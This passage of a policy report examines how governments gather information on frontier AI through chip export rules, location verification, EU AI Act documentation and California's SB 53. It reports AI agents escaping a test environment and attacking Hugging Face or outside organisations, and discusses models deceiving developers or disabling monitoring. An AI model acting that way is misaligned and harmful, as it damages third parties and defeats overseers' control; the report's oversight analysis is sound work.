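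Law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each restricted company or to all such customers together. If it applies to each company, a Chinese developer could rent through several shell companies that each stay below the limit, unless the operator discovers their common parent. If it applies to all of them together, the operator has to check even its small customers.

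Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is American. They must report these exempt shipments every month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the end users, the product, the quantity and the date. For other shipments, officials have to rely on licence applications, which describe what a buyer intends to do. Officials will therefore get their most regular information about American companies and their subsidiaries, which Washington distrusts least.

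The use of chips can change after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs permission before it starts providing computing above the threshold to a Chinese company, even if the hardware never moves. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them. American officials may have trouble learning of a change that a foreign operator doesn't report, so the host country's cooperation would help. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

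BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable, with good reason, since a company that read the advice of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably have concluded that renting was lawful. If Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers but smuggled none, the outcome of any case against it may depend on whether the rentals were legal at the time.

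### Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer checks for the largest AI customers of cloud companies. The government would set a compute threshold and update it over time. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records, report high-risk customers and cut off service if the government required it. Export controls can only allow or forbid a sale, whereas a cloud provider can end access at any time.

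According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a cloud provider knows a customer's chip use from its bills, and can often tell training from inference by how the chips communicate, without reading the customer's data or code. But it can't see a customer's total use if the customer also rents from its competitors, so a government would have to combine reports from several companies.

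The Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and the ultimate owners of their accounts, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked, while the identity checks were based on an earlier order from January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

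Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably not have covered Megaspeed, a foreign company that rents out its own chips. It would have applied only if Megaspeed had resold an American cloud service. The November 2026 rule covers such companies through the hardware they buy, but private companies carry out the checks, and the government sees them only through a licence application or an investigation.

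### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove that it is near a trusted server by answering a message quickly (Brass and Aarne, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, 2024). The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

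No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × 1 millisecond ÷ 2 = 150 km

The real distance is shorter, because light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to 100 km. The chip also needs some time to compute its signature. A cautious official would still use 150 km, since someone cheating might have a faster connection.

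The area within 150 km of a server in Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so one measurement can't show which country the chip is in. But it can easily show that the chip is not in China. Hainan, an island in China's far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds limits the distance to 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan and mainland China. A reply after 20 milliseconds is inconclusive, because a slow network can cause the same delay as a long distance. Measurements from more servers in different places narrow the area where the chip could be.

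A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its responses but can't make it seem closer. Passing the message through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back. The serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and have another device in Singapore respond, so the method depends on how well the key is protected. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in storage or in China, so someone has to check in person.

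Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would legally require exported AI chips to have a location verification mechanism within 180 days. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else. Neither measure would reveal who was renting the chip.

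### The state of the law

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was closer to passing than it had ever been. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it and two related bills in the annual defence bill.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
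|---|---|---|
| **Remote-access rule** | Requires licences for chips in data centres that serve restricted customers | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| **Cloud customer rule of January 2024** | Identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposed; no final version appears to exist |
| **Remote Access Security Act** | Gives BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026; not law |
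| **Chip Security Act** | Location verification and reports of diversion | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet passed |
| **AI Overwatch Act** | Bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet passed |
| **Match Act** | Restricts sales of chip-making equipment to China | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet passed |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills that Scott cleared have a good chance of becoming law as part of it. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

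The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, but it matters for the new rule's legal footing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the act, apparently assuming it needed new powers. A company challenging the rule in court could use this to argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. The remote-access ban in the AI Overwatch Act would weaken that argument for the most advanced chips, if Congress passes the act in the form that Lau and colleagues describe.

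### Objections and replies

Cloud customers worry about privacy, because records of their computing use can reveal business plans. The proposed checks collect identities, ownership and amounts of computing, not data or code, and a threshold exempts most customers. At the earlier price of $2 per H100-hour, using 760 H100s around the clock would cost about $13 million a year. These limits protect privacy less if operators must check small customers for a common parent company. Spies could also still steal the collected records, a risk shared by the 2024 reporting rule.

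The cost of checking customers depends mainly on how far up the chain of ownership a provider has to look. Checking a passport or company register is cheap, but tracing a shell company through several countries may take weeks and still fail. Large cloud companies already screen customers against sanctions lists, so small operators would bear most of the extra burden. Checking a chip's location requires only software and a few servers if the chip already has a protected key, but chips without one would be much harder to cover.

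The most forceful security objection has come from Nvidia, whose chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches or back doors into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That is a strong argument against letting anyone disable a chip remotely, but a location check doesn't require that ability. The chip only has to sign a number and return it. Still, any feature that responds to outside messages needs careful design, and a list of where all advanced chips are would need protection.

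Lost sales are the hardest objection to assess. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, and stricter rules could push those customers towards Huawei. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking features in a chip designed for their market, so even a harmless location check could put off buyers there. Supporters of controls reply that the policy is meant to prevent some sales. That answers the objection for chips that would have gone to China, but not for sales lost because a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers buys from another supplier to avoid the paperwork. There is no reliable estimate of how many such data centres would switch.

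## Model documentation under the European Union's AI Act

Export controls give officials records of chips and customers but very little information about the models that run on the chips. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide information about their models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

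### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. This is hard to check, so in July 2025 the Commission published *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025). The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not covered, however much compute its training used.

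The higher threshold is in *Article 51* of the Act itself, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law classes such a model as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society, and gives its developer extra duties. All three Llama 3.1 models are above the lower threshold, but only the 405B model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the higher one.

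Passing the 10²⁵ threshold no longer takes a huge investment. It costs about $14 million at the Grok 4 price used earlier, and Colossus 2 could do it in just over six hours. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the version of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two-week period starts then. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking the total, including any training after release. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before the public does.

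Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain the method. It doesn't have to include the cluster's location, the release date or any test results.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size and training data. The developer cannot use safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

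The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The legal criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The cost, duration or energy use of training can be used to indicate compute. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. These criteria could cover a small model that performs unusually well, but officials first have to find out that it exists.

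### What counts as training compute

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. The guidelines give examples.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
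| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Training a stronger model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Counting discarded data matters for reinforcement learning, where a model's discarded attempts can account for most of the operations.

The rules are more lenient on distillation, because they count the compute used to generate training data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A larger model with a trillion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, even if training the larger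 model took 10²⁶. If the generated text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it isn't counted either, and the total falls to 3 × 10²⁴.

Developers may estimate compute from the chips or from the model and its data, using the same two formulas as outside analysts. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, far less than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its "confident" grade. A developer whose estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations may therefore be above the threshold without knowing it.

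### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. According to the guidelines, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to 5.2 trillion tokens of further training. One company independent of Meta might exceed that threshold while another stays below it.

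| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| **Further training data** | 5.1 trillion tokens | 5.3 trillion tokens |
| **Compute for the modification** | 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Share of the original compute** | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| **Cost at $2 per H100-hour** | About $17 million | About $18 million |
| **Duties as the model's provider** | None | Notify the Commission, document the modification, assess risks, report incidents |

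The difference between the companies is well within the 30% error that the guidelines allow. The company just below the one-third limit has also used more than the 10²⁵ floating-point operations that would bring a model trained from scratch under the strictest rules. The Commission calls the limit "indicative", so it could still hold that company responsible if the model's abilities or risks had changed significantly.

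If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both companies in the table would then far exceed it. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore increase the legal burden on companies that modify its model.

The rule also seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so it isn't clear that either company would have to notify the Commission. Such cases may be rare for now, since the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third limit.

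### Who receives which information

The main source of detail is the technical documentation that *Article 53* requires for every general-purpose model. Annex XI of the Act lists its minimum contents:

- **Compute and training time:** the number of operations, the duration of training and other relevant details.
- **Energy:** known or estimated consumption, which the developer may derive from the compute if it has no measurement.
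- **Data:** their type, origin, quantity and main characteristics, how the developer selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias.
- **Design:** the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and reasons for the main choices.
- **Testing, in more detail for models with systemic risk:** the evaluation methods and results, known limitations, and any adversarial tests by the developer or outsiders.

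Officials can check some of these items against each other. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, so at 1.3 kW per chip the servers used up to about 40 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported the same compute on the same chips but only 5 gigawatt-hours, it would need to explain the difference.

Most of this documentation stays with the developer until an authority asks for it.

| Recipient | Information |
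|---|---|
| **The public** | A summary of the training content; the Commission's list of models with systemic risk |
| **Downstream companies, which build products on the model** | Its intended tasks and permitted uses, architecture, number of parameters, input limits and licence; the type and origin of its data |
| **The AI Office, without asking** | Notices of models above 10²⁵ operations; reports of serious incidents |
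| **The AI Office and national authorities, on request** | The full technical documentation, including compute, training time, energy and test results |

Annex XII lists the minimum information that model providers must give downstream companies. It does not include training compute or the number of training tokens, so a company that wants to modify a model may lack the figures it needs to apply the one-third rule.

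Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them. The European Commission (2025) published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter covers documentation for all general-purpose models. It includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two annexes and marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The developer keeps the completed form on file, and the AI Office receives it only on request.

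Under the safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, the AI Office receives more information without having to request it. Signatories send the office a model report around the time of release. The report describes the model and its behaviour, documents the risk assessment and tests, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is much more useful than the initial notice for judging what a model can do, although the developer chooses and interprets most of the evidence.

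The signatories of the code of practice include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

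### Serious incidents

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. According to the Commission, serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including theft of its weights and the model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

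Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this definition. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials called these briefings voluntary. The definition's wording about breaches "related to the model" could cover a model that attacks someone else's computers, but none of its examples clearly describes such an attack.

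### The first requests for information

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

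The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday, and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

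Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". It gives the maximum fine for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer as the full €15 million or 3%. Under separate rules for AI systems, companies may ignore a simple request.

By 11 October, according to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. But Mondaq's account suggests that most of these companies had received the questions about copyright. The Commission has published none of the replies.

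A few days later, Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient. These may be the August requests, since Virkkunen described the same subjects.

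Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of its main pre-training run, which supports the Commission's case. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer could argue that the duties don't yet apply to an unreleased model under test.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has consulted on procedures for such evaluations, including how to choose independent experts. As of early December, it appeared to have made no public finding of a breach and issued no fine.

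### Trade secrets, burden and staff

Complete documentation would help a competitor, because it covers design choices, data sources and the reasons behind them. The Act requires authorities to keep this information confidential, and developers may withhold trade secrets from downstream companies. The documents also stay with the developer until an authority asks for them, so there is no central archive of every model's documentation for a spy to steal. But this also means that officials start with little more than a compute figure if the developer hasn't signed the Code.

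A developer's sources are harder to keep secret in the public training summary, which must reveal something about them to help copyright holders find out whether the developer used their work. The Act asks for a "sufficiently detailed" summary, which allows a developer to describe its sources without listing every document.

Meta rejected the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The complaint has some merit where the rules rely on vague terms or indicative limits, as the two modifiers show. It is weaker for the core documentation, most of which a frontier developer already has. The burden is heavier for smaller developers, which can now afford to train models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine of €15 million is more than 3% of turnover. The Commission has promised to give particular consideration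 to developers releasing their first model with systemic risk, and it may reduce a fine if the developer complied with the Code.

The AI Office also needs staff who can understand companies' answers. Financial Express reports that it gained 38 staff members as enforcement began. Even if all 38 worked on the first requests, there would be little more than one for each company, and a security file may need several kinds of expert. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, a lead scientific adviser and a confidential whistleblowing tool. Downstream companies can report suspected breaches through a European Commission complaints channel, described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These sources help officials decide which developers to question first, but they also give staff more to read.

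## Developer reports under California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, mainly asks developers how they manage catastrophic risks, whereas the European Union requires technical documentation for most general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law follows the "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group Newsom had convened. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded his bill to include the group's ideas, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that AI companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they have much of the technical expertise, and government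 bodies check their claims. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One works at the state office that receives companies' reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

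| Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | Not covered |
| B | 7 × 10²⁵ in pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning | $200 million | Frontier developer |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million, but its parent has $600 million | Large frontier developer |

If Company A sold its model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission, whose threshold is a tenth of California's, but it has no obligations under California's law. The statute doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a stronger model used for distillation, so a capable distilled model could stay below California's threshold.

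California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which they often can't when the threshold is based on compute.

### What developers must disclose

Most reports that stay confidential go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

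| Disclosure | Who must make it | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days |
| **Transparency report** | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| **Summary of risks from internal use** | Large frontier developers | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
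| **Critical safety incident** | All frontier developers | OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| **Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury** | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

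A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But a large developer must then follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to give outside testers four weeks before every release. A company also has 30 days to publish changes to its framework, so it could release a model under a weaker commitment before the public learns of the change.

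The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of required tests would go out of date quickly, but a required reporting format would not, and it would make companies much easier to compare.

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company, nearly all of which a customer would find on the product page. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. They don't have to state the training compute, number of parameters or sources of data.

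Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 gives OES no power to demand it.

The summaries on internal use are the most unusual part of the law, since they concern models that may never reach the market. The developer must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes and can propose its own schedule. The law requires OES to protect the summaries and limit who sees them. It also requires OES to review incident reports from developers, but it doesn't require OES to review the summaries.

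Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. Company B, which is not a large developer, must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. For a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3% of turnover.

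### Which incidents count

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

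| Event | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No |
| The thief uses the weights in an attack that injures someone | Yes |
| A model escapes control and causes $500 million in damage, but no injuries | Probably not, unless it also deceived its developer |
| A model secretly disables monitoring during ordinary work in the company | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
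| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No |

The first row shows the most serious gap, because the authorities would want to know about a theft before anyone is hurt. The European guidelines have no such gap. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes thefts that cause only property damage.

The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has more time to report. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Members of the public, including these researchers, can also report incidents to OES.

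### Employees as a source of information

An employee may know about a problem that the company has not reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information and can disclose it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

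An employee who claims retaliation only has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and report quarterly to the company's officers and directors.

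SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The title overstates the problem, since the protection for safety staff is strong and California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also appears to exclude contractors, because the definition refers only to employees.

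### The first year

The public has learned very little from the confidential reports so far. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the reporting portal, explains what to submit but gives no numbers. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information. Anonymising it will be difficult because there are so few large developers that readers may recognise one from even a short description of an incident.

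In SB 53, the Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made publication compulsory but did not prescribe the level of detail. Ten months after it took effect, *Trust but Verify* still listed the appropriate level of detail among the choices facing California, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

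No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. California's main action against a developer is a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On its cover page, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, so OpenAI probably had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents' deception met the fourth definition. The attack happened during a security test, and lawyers could argue over whether the test was designed to provoke the deception.

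One allegation in the complaint closely resembles a violation of SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while telling the public that its safeguards were adequate. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If those policies are part of OpenAI's framework, the state could have a case under either law.

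Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled, the total could be far higher. The state also wants a court order requiring safer testing, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than a small fine.

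The case also shows how hard it is for a state to get details from an unwilling company. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September about other incidents and risks, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state therefore doesn't know the full scope of the problem.

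OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

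### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments have brought its scope close to SB 53's (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences minor but meaningful in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*.

New York adds an oversight office and requires large developers to register and disclose their owners. California has no register, so it depends on developers to recognise that they are covered. Ownership records would help officials apply the revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue, and see whether a foreign company controls a developer. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

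Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would save developers from sending the same report to several states, but each additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026, does more to verify companies' claims. It requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor working inside the company could check whether it ran the tests described in its framework and whether its published summary matches the results. A compliance audit would be less useful if the framework set a low standard that the company could easily meet.

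In September 2026, California also adopted a law creating a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a register of auditors with rules on their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to accounting firms. However, auditors of frontier AI have far fewer settled standards than accountants, who can rely on detailed standards for what a correct set of accounts looks like.

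The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws form a coherent system that moves American regulation towards something like the EU's AI Act. This is true of the duties to manage risk and report incidents, but less so of the information available to officials, because SB 53 does not give OES powers like the European Commission's to demand a model's full documentation or evaluate the model itself.

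### What the state reports leave out

SB 53 concentrates on risk management and provides little or nothing on several of the subjects a government needs to know about.

| Category | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Summaries of risk assessments | Full test results and access to the model |
| **Training compute** | A duty that begins at 10²⁶ operations | The actual figure and how the company calculated it |
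| **Infrastructure** | Nothing about private clusters | Location, size and power |
| **Access holders** | A description of how the company protects unreleased weights | Chip owners, cloud customers and lists of who has the weights |
| **Developers and internal use** | Safety frameworks and confidential summaries | A register of developers |
| **Pace of progress** | A yearly review of the law's definitions | Planned training runs and forecasts |

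New York's law adds the register but does not fill the gaps on clusters and chips. A California official who received a report of stolen weights would therefore have no state record of which clusters could run the model. The 2023 US reporting order covered clusters, possession of weights and planned training runs, but no federal duty has replaced it.

### Federal proposals

The Great American AI Act is the most detailed federal proposal to have attracted support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The analysis by LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, describes three provisions that matter here:

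- Section 111 would require frontier developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, much as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.
- Section 112 would set up a system of independent auditors.
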